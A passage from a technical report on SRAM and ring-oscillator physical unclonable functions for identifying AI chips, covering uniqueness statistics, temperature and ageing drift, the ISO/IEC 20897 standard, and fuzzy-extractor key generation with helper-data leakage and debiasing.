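*P*(confuse) = Σ C(256, *k*) / 2²⁵⁶, for *k* from 0 to 64

This is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Ten million chips form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, so the expected number of confusable pairs is 0.012, and the chance that the registry contains any is about 1 per cent. Because matching tolerates errors, the response separates the chips only about as well as a much shorter, error-free random number of 52 bits would.

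If only 128 of the bits are independent, as in the example with exact copies, the 25 per cent threshold allows 32 differences among them. The chance of confusing two given chips rises to 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, so the registry would contain about 320,000 confusable pairs. About one chip in 16 would match at least one other.

| Response | Average inter-chip distance | Chance of rejecting the right chip | Chance of confusing two given chips | Expected confusable pairs among ten million chips |
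|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 independent, balanced bits | 50% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.012 |
| 256 independent bits, each with a 60/40 bias | 48% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.7 |
| 128 independent, balanced bits | 50% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 320,000 |

Ranking these responses by average distance would put them in the wrong order, because the correlated one has the ideal average of 50 per cent but hundreds of thousands of confusable pairs, while the one with a 48 per cent average has fewer than two.

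A stricter threshold would help only partly. If the verifier allowed 24 differences among the 128 independent bits instead of 32, about 11 confusable pairs would remain, and the verifier would reject the right chip about once in 38,000 checks. A longer response is a better remedy as long as the additional bits are independent, and SRAM has plenty of cells.

A similar calculation applies to a key-generating PUF. Its error correction has to accept any response close enough to the enrolled one, so a second chip with a very similar response could recover the first chip's key if it had the first chip's correction data.

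### Measurements of real chips

Kietzmann and colleagues read the full 64 kilobytes of SRAM in 708 microcontrollers of one model, installed in a French research testbed. The average inter-chip distance was about 48 per cent, and the highest bit error rate in repeated readings of one device was 8.6 per cent, close to the 8 per cent in the example. Min-entropy was about 0.75 per bit. At that rate, a 128-bit key needs at least 171 bits of memory, and more with error correction, which reveals some information about the response.

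On average, 50.8 per cent of the bits in a device were ones. Each response looked almost balanced because opposite biases cancelled out within the chip. Some bit positions held a 1 on about 40 per cent of devices, and the others on about 60 per cent. The devices came from two production lots and four wafers, and the team found no significant differences between these batches.

Someone who has measured many chips of the same model could exploit such a bias without touching the target. In the ten-million-chip example with a 60/40 bias, a decoy could answer with the more common value at each position. It would get 60 per cent of the bits right on average and have a chance of about 1 in 3 million of passing for a given chip. That answer would match about three chips in the registry, whereas a random answer would almost certainly match none.

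Wilde and colleagues estimated that the 256 bits from neighbouring pairs of ring oscillators contained about 241 bits of entropy, assuming independence. This is Shannon entropy, which measures average unpredictability and is never lower than min-entropy, so it is not directly comparable with the min-entropy of 0.75 per bit for SRAM.

Large samples are rare in PUF research. Wilde and Pehl examined almost 200 publications from 2002 to 2018 and found that most tested fewer than 20 devices. In *A Large Scale Characterization of RO-PUF*, Maiti, Casarona and colleagues tested 125 FPGAs, an early record.

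Bias at a particular position is hard to measure with a small sample. If 10 of 20 chips have a 1 there, the 99 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 25 to 75 per cent. Wilde and Pehl calculate that narrowing it to 45 to 55 per cent takes between 658 and 680 chips, depending on the statistical method. A practical acceptance test needs more, because with only that many chips, sampling error would make many good positions fail. A manufacturer would have to test 6,674 chips to accept 99 per cent of positions whose true share is between 48 and 52 per cent while still excluding those outside 45 to 55.

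Small samples also make min-entropy estimates too low. Sixteen fair coin flips split eight and eight only about one time in five, and every other result counts as bias in the formula. Even a perfect PUF would score only about 0.75 on average in a test of 16 chips. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, tested 16 Arduino boards and reported a min-entropy of 0.65 per bit, with 62.7 per cent of the bits being ones. If every position had that same bias, the true min-entropy would be 0.67, and 16 boards would give an estimate of about 0.65. The average distance would be 2 × 0.627 × 0.373, or 46.8 per cent, which matches their measurement. Their boards probably had somewhat more entropy than the estimate suggests, though clearly less than the ideal.

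Rare coincidences are even harder to measure because a test sample contains far fewer pairs of chips than a full registry. Sixteen boards form 120 pairs and 708 form about 250,000, while ten million chips form 50 trillion. In the correlated example, the chance of finding even one confusable pair among 708 chips would be less than 0.2 per cent, although the full registry would have 320,000 such pairs. A few dozen boards can reveal a badly designed PUF, and the spread of their distances can reveal strong correlation. But the error rate for millions of chips has to come from a statistical model, and its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about independence.

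A sample must also represent the chips in the registry. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 boards each of two closely related microcontrollers and found that one model was consistently noisier than the other. The large samples described here are microcontrollers and FPGAs made with much older processes than current AI chips. A maker of AI chips would need to measure its own product, preferably across many wafers and throughout production.

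### What ISO/IEC 20897 asks for

The international standard for PUFs, ISO/IEC 20897, has two parts. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), sets out six security requirements:

- Steadiness, meaning that the same chip keeps giving nearly the same response
- Randomness of the response bits
- Uniqueness, meaning that different chips give different responses
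- Tamper-resistance
- Mathematical unclonability, or resistance to a model that predicts the responses
- Physical unclonability, or resistance to a physical copy

Part 1 also defines the two error probabilities in the ten-million-chip example. The false rejection rate is the probability that two responses from the same PUF differ by more than the threshold, and the false acceptance rate is the probability that responses from two different PUFs differ by no more than the threshold. Part 1 states that real PUFs are neither identically distributed nor independent, and it uses some of its requirements to measure how distinct they are.

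Part 2, published by ISO/IEC in 2022 under the same title, describes a test for each requirement. Evaluators inspect the reasoning behind the design and compare statistics from a single PUF or a batch with specified thresholds. The detailed statistical tests for steadiness, randomness and uniqueness are in annexes marked informative, so they are not mandatory. In a purchase, the buyer specifies the requirements, and the vendor evaluates the PUF and reports the results. Both parts note that some requirements may not be measurable.

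A statement that a chip meets ISO/IEC 20897 is therefore of little use in judging a registry unless it comes with the thresholds, the number of chips tested and the test for correlation. For export control, a regulator would also want someone other than the vendor to repeat the measurements. The test methods may change, since ISO/IEC registered a project in March 2026 to revise Part 2, and the project page now lists a working group's draft.

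### Singling out a chip and proving its identity

Part 1 treats device identification and device authentication as separate uses, and only authentication involves proof. A false acceptance rate of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ describes accidental matches between chips that return their own responses, so it offers no protection against a decoy that replays a recorded response. The recording differs from the enrolled response in about 20 bits, just as a fresh reading would, so the decoy passes no matter how unique the response is.

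## How responses drift with temperature, voltage and age

A maker typically enrols a chip at about 25 °C, and the chip must give nearly the same response years later in a hot rack. Noise flips a few bits at random in every reading. Heat, supply voltage and the speed of power-up can shift a circuit's balance while the condition lasts. Ageing alters the transistors, and part of that change is permanent.

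These changes need different remedies. If 90 per cent of power-ups set a cell to 1, a majority vote over nine power-ups gives the wrong value less than once in 1,000 votes. But if heat or age has reversed the cell's usual value, most readings are wrong, and the vote gives the wrong value too.

### Heat, supply voltage and power-up speed

Heating a transistor lowers its threshold voltage and slows the charge carriers in its channel. The two inverters in an SRAM cell respond slightly differently to heat, so a nearly balanced cell may tend to power up as 1 at 25 °C and as 0 at 50 °C. Heat also increases electrical noise.

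Zeinzinger and colleagues measured both effects in two related 90-nanometre microcontrollers, the STM32F401RE and the STM32F446RE. They placed 14 boards of one type at a time in a temperature chamber and took 50 readings per board at each of three temperatures. They compared these readings with a reference for each board, averaged from 50 readings at 25 °C.

| Microcontroller | Bit error rate at 10 °C | At 25 °C | At 50 °C |
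|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The worst reading from an F446RE at 50 °C had 11.4 per cent errors. To measure noise alone, the team also compared readings taken at the same temperature. By this measure, the F446RE was almost twice as noisy as the F401RE at 50 °C. Both types were least noisy at 10 °C but had more errors there than at 25 °C, so the extra errors in the cold must come from cells whose preference had shifted. The error rate therefore depends on the distance from the enrolment temperature as well as on the heat itself. The team could not explain why two such similar chips behaved so differently.

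Supply voltage has much less effect on SRAM, because both inverters in a cell share the same supply. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2017) varied a microcontroller's supply from 3.125 to 3.5 volts and saw a negligible change in errors. The speed of power-up also seems to matter little. In *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025) simulated supply rise times from 1 to 50 microseconds and found only slightly fewer errors with slower rises.

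A restart does not always cut power to the memory. Zeinzinger and colleagues warn that a brief voltage dip can reset a microcontroller while its SRAM keeps the old data, and the chip then cannot recover its PUF response.

### How transistors age

Measurements of ageing chips show that the variations behind an SRAM PUF change after manufacturing. *SRAM PUF*, a web page from Synopsys, which sells the technology, describes them as permanently fixed during manufacturing.

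Responses drift with age mainly because of bias temperature instability. While a transistor is on, the voltage on its gate creates defects at the boundary between the silicon and the gate's insulating layer. These defects trap charge and raise the threshold voltage, and heat speeds up the process. The effect is strongest in the transistors that pull an output up to the supply voltage, although newer insulating materials have made it significant in the pull-down transistors too. Some of the shift disappears once the transistor turns off.

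*Impact of Aging on the Reliability of Delay PUFs* (Karimi, Danger and Guilley, 2018) models the threshold shift as growing with the fourth root of the time under stress. In that model, a transistor that is always on undergoes 30 per cent of its ten-year shift in the first month.

Hot-carrier damage mostly happens when a transistor switches. The electric field along the channel accelerates some charge carriers enough to enter the insulating layer, where they stay. This also raises the threshold voltage, mainly in pull-down transistors, and the increase hardly reverses. Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs*, argue that SRAM cells also suffer related damage without switching, in transistors that are off but have a high voltage across them.

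Bias temperature instability tends to shift an SRAM cell away from its preferred power-up value. While the cell holds that value, the pull-up transistor whose lower threshold voltage produced it stays on, and its threshold rises. The other pull-up transistor is off, and its threshold changes little. The cell in the earlier example had a mismatch of 12 millivolts and almost never started in the wrong state. If ageing raises the lower threshold by 10 millivolts, the mismatch falls to 2 millivolts and, with the same noise, the cell starts in the wrong state about one time in five. A further rise of a few millivolts would reverse the cell's preferred value.

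If the chip leaves the start-up value in place, the drift slows as a cell nears balance, because the cell can then start in either state and both pull-up transistors spend time under stress.

### Two years of power-ups

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of aging under normal conditions. From 8 February 2017 to 8 February 2019, they repeatedly switched 16 Arduino Leonardo boards on for 3.8 seconds and off for 1.6 seconds at room temperature. Each board powered up about 11 million times, giving around 175 million measurements across all the boards. For each month, the team took 1,000 consecutive readings from every board and compared them with that board's first reading.

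Over the two years, the average bit error rate rose from 2.49 to 2.97 per cent, a relative increase of 19.3 per cent. In the kilobyte of memory that the team read from each board, the number of wrong bits rose from about 204 to 243. The highest rate for any board went from 2.72 to 3.25 per cent. The share of cells that always started the same way in 1,000 readings fell from 85.9 to 83.7 per cent. Ageing therefore made the responses less repeatable, but it did not make them less distinct, because the average distance between different boards' responses stayed at 46.8 per cent.

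Most other studies use accelerated ageing, heating the chip or raising its voltage to simulate years of use in days or weeks. Wang and colleagues compare their result with an earlier accelerated test of a 65-nanometre chip, where the error rate rose from 5.3 to 7.2 per cent, a relative increase of 36 per cent, over the equivalent of two years. They conclude that accelerated tests overestimated the drift. However, the two experiments used different chips, so the test method may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also worked for Intrinsic ID, which sold SRAM PUFs.

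Accelerated tests are likely to overestimate the effects of ageing because they usually apply constant stress, which gives the transistors no time to recover. Santana-Andreo and colleagues held 832 cells of a 65-nanometre chip in their preferred states for 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts, about twice the normal supply. The average error rate rose from 0.78 to 7.93 per cent, then fell to 5.50 per cent after a day and a half without power and 5.33 per cent after two weeks. Reading the cells immediately after the stress therefore overstates the lasting damage.

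Converting test hours into years of use is another weak point. Several studies use the acceleration factor

*F* = (*V*ₛ/*V*₀)^(*α*/*n*) × exp[(*E*/*kn*)(1/*T*ₛ − 1/*T*₀)]

where *V*ₛ and *T*ₛ are the voltage and absolute temperature in the test, *V*₀ and *T*₀ are the normal values, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Both Masoumian and colleagues and Gao and colleagues take *α* = 3.5, *n* = 0.25 and *E* = −0.02 electronvolts. With these values, raising the voltage by 10 per cent makes ageing 3.8 times faster, while heating the chip from 25 to 75 °C makes it only 1.56 times faster, the factor that Masoumian and colleagues use. Gao and colleagues report a factor of 11.03 for 80 °C, but their own constants give about 1.6. Their 48-hour test would then represent about three days of normal use, not the 22 days they state.

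### Ring oscillators and arbiters

Ageing slows every ring oscillator, but it can flip a response bit only when the two oscillators being compared slow by different amounts. The earlier pair ran at 2,467 and 2,453 megahertz. If the faster one loses 1 per cent of its speed and the slower one 0.4 per cent, they end up at 2,442 and 2,443 megahertz and the response bit flips. Unlike a flip caused by heat, this one remains after the chip cools.

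Choosing pairs of ring oscillators with a wide frequency gap, as Suh and Devadas did, protects against both. *Ring Oscillator Physical Unclonable Function with Multi Level Supply Voltages* (2012) describes other ways to deal with temperature. A chip can use a different pair in each temperature range, or measure its own temperature and adjust the supply voltage to compensate. A designer can also choose voltage settings for each pair so that the same oscillator stays faster over the whole temperature range.

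An oscillator that runs only during a reading avoids most hot-carrier damage. It still undergoes bias temperature instability while idle but powered, because some of its transistors remain on. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ageing-resistant circuits, cites an FPGA design that reduced ageing degradation by 37 per cent compared with ordinary ring-oscillator PUFs.

A loop PUF uses one oscillator for both sides of the comparison. The challenge sets the delay of each element in a single loop. The circuit measures the loop's frequency with one challenge, then with every challenge bit reversed, and outputs a bit depending on which frequency is higher. Any slowing cancels out if it affects both measurements equally. Karimi and colleagues found that this design is much less sensitive to ageing than an ordinary ring-oscillator PUF.

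The two paths in an arbiter PUF also age largely together, but the latch at the end is more vulnerable. If the latch starts to favour one input, this has the same effect as adding a constant to the final lead *D*ₙ, so responses with a small lead the other way will flip. In simulations by Karimi and colleagues, the ageing-related error rate of an arbiter PUF after 20 months was up to 11 times higher with heavy use than with none. They point out that an attacker could wear out a PUF by requesting authentication repeatedly.

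### Countermeasures

The simplest way to reduce errors is to discard unstable cells at enrolment. In *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (2022), Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues powered up a 65-nanometre, 16,384-cell memory 1,000 times. About 92 per cent of the cells clearly tended towards one start-up value. The team notes that the set of suitable cells may change with age and need revision.

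Repeated readings of a new chip are not enough to find the cells that will stay stable. In the experiment by Santana-Andreo and colleagues, 788 of the 832 cells made no errors in 400 power-ups before the stress, but 91 of these were unstable immediately after it. A better test was to store a 0 or a 1 in a cell and lower the supply voltage until the cell lost it. In a strongly unbalanced cell, the voltages at which the two values are lost are far apart. The 223 cells with the widest gaps never made an error, even right after the stress.

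Some PUF circuits have a built-in test for unstable bits. Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues (2024), in *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm*, report that detecting and masking these bits reduced errors 23-fold in one design and 39-fold in another. The circuit adds a small bias to a cell, and if the output changes, the cell is likely to be unreliable under other conditions. The circuit in *ASCH-PUF* (2023) had to mask 24 per cent of its bits to bring its error rate practically to zero. The masked share stayed below 26 per cent during 96 hours at 150 °C and 1.4 volts, which the paper equates to several years of use. Enrolling a chip after some artificial ageing reduced the later increase, which would be expected if much of the drift happens early.

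Ageing can make an SRAM PUF more reliable if the chip stores the opposite of each cell's preferred start-up value. The stress then weakens the slower of the cell's two competing pull-up transistors, which increases the difference between them. Maes and van der Leest (2014), in *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, tested various storage patterns in a 65-nanometre chip. Many caused less drift than leaving the start-up values in place, and some reduced the number of errors over time.

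However, the inverse pattern reveals the response, so anyone who can read it can derive the key. The pattern may also stay in memory for as long as the chip is on. Overwriting the block with zeros removes the secret but pushes every cell towards starting as a 1, which makes cells that normally start as 0 less reliable. Random data that changes regularly spreads the stress more evenly. Switching off the block after each reading both ends the stress and removes the secret.

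A maker can also measure the chip again and replace the enrolled response. Karimi and colleagues mention protocols that detect drift and update the affected challenge-response pairs. Re-enrolling an export-controlled chip over the network brings back the risk of enrolling a decoy, because a chip that has drifted too far can no longer prove its identity. The owner could also cause the failure on purpose, since less than three hours of excess voltage increased errors in the 65-nanometre cells tenfold. A regulator would have to treat a chip that fails its identity check as missing until someone inspects it, and re-enrol it only under supervision.

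### Detecting used chips

Drift can also show that a chip has been used, and Gao and colleagues wanted to use this to detect old chips that dealers sell as new. In their method, the maker selects cells before shipping that always start in one state at room temperature and the opposite state when hot, since these are also likely to be sensitive to ageing. They tested this on three microcontroller boards with 262,144 cells each. After 48 hours at 80 °C, 15.8 per cent of the selected bits differed from their original values, compared with 9.3 per cent in repeated readings before ageing. For randomly chosen cells, the two figures differed by only about one percentage point. They calculated that 974 selected bits are enough to limit each type of error, mistaking a used chip for new or a new chip for used, to about one in 1,000.

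An inspector could use such a test on an AI chip that its owner claims to have kept in storage. The chip would need a separate block of memory for the test, because the inspector has to read the start-up values, and the values that supply the identity key must remain secret. The owner might try to hide the wear by storing inverse values. Gao and colleagues consider this too expensive for counterfeiters of cheap chips, but the argument is weaker for an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

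### What carries over to AI accelerators

Data-centre accelerators run hot for years and are made with much newer processes than most of the chips in these studies. *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs*, by Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, provides the closest temperature measurements. The team tested three chips with fin-shaped transistors, or FinFETs: a 16-nanometre Nvidia Jetson TX2, a 14-nanometre NXP processor and a 7-nanometre Xilinx Versal AI Core. The Nvidia and Xilinx chips can run AI models, but they are not the large accelerators that export controls target. The highest error rates were about 14, 10 and 11 per cent respectively, and temperature had little effect. The team suggests that heat increases both the noise and the mismatch between transistors, and that these effects largely cancel.

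A later study of 7- and 14-nanometre memory, *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2023), found a different problem with heat. The start-up values formed stripes, with alternating groups of columns biased towards 1 and towards 0. In the 7-nanometre chip, the bias grew steadily with temperature. The team attributes the stripes to unequal power wiring to the two inverters in each cell, combined with a layout that mirrors neighbouring cells. The bias makes the response easier to guess, and it also means that some errors in a hot chip follow a pattern rather than occurring independently.

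The evidence on ageing is mixed. *SRAM PUF Quality and Reliability Comparison* (2017) found that ageing made only a reasonably small percentage of bits unstable in 28-nanometre chips and 16-nanometre FinFET chips. In the 2025 study, Masoumian and colleagues kept four 14-nanometre memories on two boards at 75 °C for 18 weeks, with each memory storing its own start-up values. Error rates rose from 4–6 per cent to just under 13 per cent. The team equates this to about half a year of normal use. When the memories stored the inverse values, the error rates fell.

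| Study | Chip | Ageing conditions | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Arduino microcontroller | Two years at room temperature | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues | 65 nm | 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts | 0.78% | 7.93%, then 5.33% after two weeks off |
| Masoumian and colleagues (2025) | 14 nm FinFET | 18 weeks at 75 °C | 4–6% | Under 13% |

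Masoumian and colleagues report an increase of 1 to 1.2 percentage points a month for their 14-nanometre memory, about 50 times faster than the Arduino boards' 0.02 points a month. They compare their figure with 0.74 per cent for the Arduino boards, but that is a relative increase. They also extrapolate their rate to an increase of at least 36 per cent over three years, although bias temperature instability slows with time. Their own simulation, which covers about three years, gives a lower figure, with 17.5 per cent of cells needing correction. Wang and colleagues say that error correction can handle rates of up to 25 per cent.

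For an accelerator, 75 °C is closer to a normal working temperature than to a stress test, so the 14-nanometre result may be a better guide than the Arduino result. None of these studies measured a data-centre accelerator, or a chip with the gate-all-around transistors that are replacing FinFETs in the newest processes. The 5-nanometre circuits from Kudva and colleagues at Nvidia come closest in process technology, but they are purpose-built PUF cells, not ordinary SRAM.

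Drift in an accelerator's PUF may depend more on how long the PUF is powered than on how hot the chip runs. An accelerator might restart only once in several weeks and need the PUF's response for a fraction of a second each time. If the designers give the PUF its own SRAM block and cut its power after each reading, the cells will rarely be under the gate voltage that causes most of the drift, even while the rest of the chip is at 75 °C.

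## Turning a noisy response into a fixed key

A verifier that compares PUF responses can tolerate a few wrong bits, but a cryptographic key must be exact. A private key with one wrong bit is a different key, so its signatures do not match the public key in the chip's certificate and the verifier rejects the genuine chip.

If each bit is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, an *n*-bit response is entirely correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Karimian gives this approximation for keys made from biometric measurements, and it also applies to PUFs. At an error rate of 2.5 per cent, like that of the new Arduino boards, a 128-bit response would be entirely correct in about one reading in 25. At 15 per cent, a cautious allowance for a hot and ageing chip, it would be correct in about one reading in a billion.

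The chip cannot keep a copy of the enrolled response to correct against, because that copy would itself be a stored key. It could try flipping different combinations of bits until the key works, which is practical for three errors among 128 bits (341,376 combinations) but not for 19 (about 2 × 10²²). Key generators therefore save non-secret helper data at enrolment, which the chip uses to correct later errors.

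### Fuzzy extractors

The standard theory comes from work on fingerprints and iris scans, which are also noisy. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, the full version of a 2004 conference paper, define a fuzzy extractor as a pair of procedures. The first runs once, at enrolment. It takes the response and outputs a key and the helper data. The second takes a later response and the helper data, and outputs the key again. The pair must meet two conditions:

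- Correctness: if the later response differs from the enrolled one in at most *t* bits, the second procedure returns exactly the same key. Beyond *t* errors there is no guarantee.
- Security: if the response has at least a specified amount of min-entropy, the key is within *ε* of uniformly random, even for someone who has the helper data.

"Within *ε*" means that no test, even with unlimited computing power, can distinguish the key from a truly random string with an advantage greater than *ε*. Dodis and colleagues suggest that an *ε* of 2⁻⁸⁰ is small enough in practice.

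Most designs first use error correction to recover the enrolled response, then use a hash function to condense it into the key. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string that looks random. It can spread the response's unpredictability evenly over the key but cannot increase it.

### The code-offset construction

An error-correcting code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ from each other in many positions. If a few bits of a codeword flip, the result is still closer to that codeword than to any other, so a decoder can recover the original codeword. A code with 2ᵏ codewords of *n* bits each has dimension *k*.

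A PUF response is random and will almost never be a codeword. The code-offset construction solves this by recording the difference between the response and a codeword. At enrolment, the maker reads the response *r*, picks a random codeword *c* and publishes the helper data *s* = *r* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ is XOR applied bit by bit. At a later start-up, the chip

1. reads a noisy response *r* ⊕ *e*, where *e* has a 1 at every wrong bit;
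2. XORs it with the helper data, which gives *c* ⊕ *e*, the codeword with the same errors;
3. decodes this to *c*;
4. XORs *c* with the helper data to recover *r*;
5. hashes *r* into the key.

The simplest code repeats one bit, so a seven-fold repetition code has only two codewords, 0000000 and 1111111. Suppose seven cells gave 1011001 at enrolment and the random codeword was 1111111. The helper data is their XOR, 0100110. Later the third and sixth cells flip, and the chip reads 1001011. XORing this with the helper data gives 1101101. Five of the seven bits are ones, so the decoder outputs 1111111, and XORing that with the helper data recovers the original 1011001.

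The helper data can sit in ordinary flash memory outside the chip. In *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*, Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015) assume that an attacker can read and change the data, because keeping it secret would require the secure on-chip storage that a PUF is supposed to replace.

### A worked example

Suppose 15 per cent of the bits are wrong. A BCH code, a widely used type of error-correcting code, can encode 131 bits as a 255-bit codeword and correct any 18 errors. About 38 of the 255 bits would be wrong, so this code would fail on its own. A repetition code can handle high error rates but uses many cells, so designers often apply repetition first and then a BCH code to correct the remaining errors. With seven cells for each of the 255 bits, the design needs 1,785 SRAM cells.

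A group of seven gives the wrong bit if at least four of its cells are wrong:

*P*(group wrong) = Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85⁷⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 4 to 7

This is 0.0121, or about 1.2 per cent. On average, about three of the 255 groups are wrong. The key fails if at least 19 are:

*P*(key fails) = Σ C(255, *k*) × 0.0121ᵏ × 0.9879²⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 19 to 255

The result is about 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one failure in nearly two billion start-ups. Delvaux and colleagues give the general form of this calculation. It is very sensitive to the error rate of the cells:

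| Cell error rate | Error rate after repetition | Chance that the key fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 15% | 1.2% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 17.5% | 2.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20% | 3.3% | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 25% | 7.1% | 0.44 |

The 17.5 per cent row matches the share of cells that needed correction after about three years in the simulation of 14-nanometre memory. At that rate, a code chosen for 15 per cent would fail thousands of times more often than intended, though still only once in 400,000 start-ups.

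These figures are averages. Delvaux and colleagues warn that failure rates differ between chips, because some happen to have more unstable cells. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but the striped bias in hot 7-nanometre memory could flip many neighbouring cells together.

A maker can lower the error rate without changing the chip by reading each cell many times at enrollment and recording its most common value. In the earlier example of SRAM cells with a mismatch of 30 millivolts and noise of 2.4 millivolts, two single readings differ in 3.6 per cent of their bits, while a single reading differs from the cells' most common values in only 2.5 per cent.

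### How much the helper data reveals

In the seven-cell example, anyone who sees the helper data 0100110 knows that the response is either that string or its opposite, 1011001. Only two of the 128 possible responses remain, so the helper data has revealed six of the response's seven bits of entropy.

The same reasoning applies to larger codes. The maker hides an *n*-bit response behind a codeword that contains only *k* random bits, so the helper data can reveal up to *n* − *k* bits. Dodis and colleagues prove that the loss of min-entropy never exceeds this. In the worked example, *n* is 1,785 and *k* is 131, so the helper data can reveal 1,654 bits. If each cell has *h* bits of min-entropy and the cells are independent, the remaining min-entropy is at least

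1785*h* − 1654

With perfect cells, this guarantee is 131 bits, enough for a 128-bit key. With *h* = 0.95, it is only about 42 bits. A 5 per cent loss of entropy in the cells cuts the guarantee by two thirds because the total entropy shrinks while the maximum disclosure stays the same. A value of 0.95 corresponds to cells that start as 1 about 51.8 per cent of the time, and the guarantee reaches zero at 52.6 per cent.

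The attacker has the helper data and the chip's public key, so he can test guesses at a 42-bit key on his own computers, without access to the chip. At 100 million guesses a second, trying every key would take about ten hours.

However, *n* − *k* is an upper limit on the loss, and a biased response usually loses less. Delvaux and colleagues derived the exact loss for a repetition code when every cell has the same bias. If a share *b* of cells start as 1, each group of seven keeps

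−log₂ *P*(at most 3 of 7), where each of the seven events has probability min(*b*, 1 − *b*)

With *b* = 51.8 per cent, each group keeps 0.893 bits, so the 255 groups together keep about 228 bits. The BCH code can reveal at most 255 − 131 = 124 of them, which leaves at least 104 bits instead of 42.

| Cells that start as 1 | Min-entropy per cell | Guaranteed by the general limit | Guaranteed with the exact repetition loss |
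|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 131 bits | 131 bits |
| 51.8% | 0.95 | 42 bits | 104 bits |
| 55% | 0.86 | None | 59 bits |
| 60% | 0.74 | None | 2 bits |

The finer calculation helps when the bias is small, but the design remains unsafe when each cell has a 60 per cent chance of starting as 1. Suppose the helper data shows that six of the seven cells used for one bit agree and one differs. The group then contains either six ones and a zero or six zeros and a one, and the first possibility is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely. Repetition therefore lets the attacker use the bias of all seven cells to guess the bit.

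In *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets* (2016), Delvaux, Gu and colleagues extended the analysis to BCH and other large codes, and to cells that tend to match their neighbours. Their method computes upper and lower limits on the remaining entropy within seconds. The lower limits were almost exact for the small codes they could check exhaustively.

Some memories produce ones and zeros in nearly equal numbers. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019), for example, reports that 49.87 per cent of the tested bits were ones. If every cell had exactly that bias, the worked example would keep at least 124 bits. But the total can be balanced even when cells at different positions have opposite biases, as in the microcontrollers that Kietzmann and colleagues measured.

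For those devices, the team chose a 192-bit random seed with five-fold repetition and estimated that 144 bits of entropy would remain, compared with 182 bits without repetition and 82 bits with 13-fold repetition. The five-fold design uses about 1,920 cells with a min-entropy of 0.75 bits each, or 1,440 bits in total, but its helper data could reveal up to 1,728 bits. The general limit therefore doesn't guarantee that any entropy remains, and the security of the key depends on the team's finer estimate of the leak.

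Dodis and colleagues can prove that the hashed key is within *ε* of random only if they give up a further 2 log₂(1/*ε*) − 2 bits. For *ε* = 2⁻⁸⁰ that is 158 bits, more than the 131 available even with perfect cells. Delvaux and colleagues explain in the 2016 paper that designers avoid this loss in practice by using a standard cryptographic hash and assuming that it behaves like a random function. Most cryptography relies on similar assumptions, but the resulting key no longer has the unconditional security that the definition requires.

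### Debiasing, soft decisions and better codes

*Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* (Maes, van der Leest and colleagues, 2015) shows that adding cells compensates for bias only up to a point. It analyses a 128-bit key generator that combines eight-fold repetition with another code and starts with 52 more bits of entropy than the key needs. The generator was secure only if between 41.8 and 58.2 per cent of the cells started as 1. These limits are based on Shannon entropy, and using min-entropy would narrow them. With enough bias, the helper data reveals as much information about each extra group of cells as the group contributes, so a larger memory no longer helps.

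Debiasing removes the bias before error correction. The classic method, which John von Neumann proposed for biased coins, divides the cells into pairs. It discards the pairs 00 and 11 and keeps the first bit of 01 and 10. If each cell starts as 1 with probability *b*, the pairs 01 and 10 each have probability *b*(1 − *b*), so the kept bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The helper data records which pairs to keep and reveals only that the two cells in each kept pair differ.

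If 30 per cent of the cells start as 1, Maes and colleagues need 5,334 cells to be almost certain of getting 1,000 balanced bits this way. A variant that keeps both bits of each pair needs 2,794. Another variant goes through the discarded pairs again, which reduces the overhead to about 1.5 cells per bit. The team recommends debiasing when fewer than 40 or more than 60 per cent of the cells start as 1, and extra entropy otherwise. Delvaux and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016. The Arduino boards, with 62.7 per cent ones, would need debiasing.

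Von Neumann's method assumes that both cells in a pair have the same bias. If the first starts as 1 on 60 per cent of chips and the second on 40 per cent, the pair 10 has probability 0.36 and the pair 01 only 0.16. The kept bit is then a 1 about 69 per cent of the time, which makes it more biased than either cell. In memory with a repeating pattern of biases, the maker must pair cells that are biased the same way.

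Discarding unstable cells to reduce errors also strengthens any existing bias towards ones or zeros. The most stable cells are furthest from balance, and a larger share of them have the more common value than in the memory as a whole. In the model that Delvaux and colleagues use, discarding the least stable half of the cells in a memory with 60 per cent ones leaves about 66 per cent ones.

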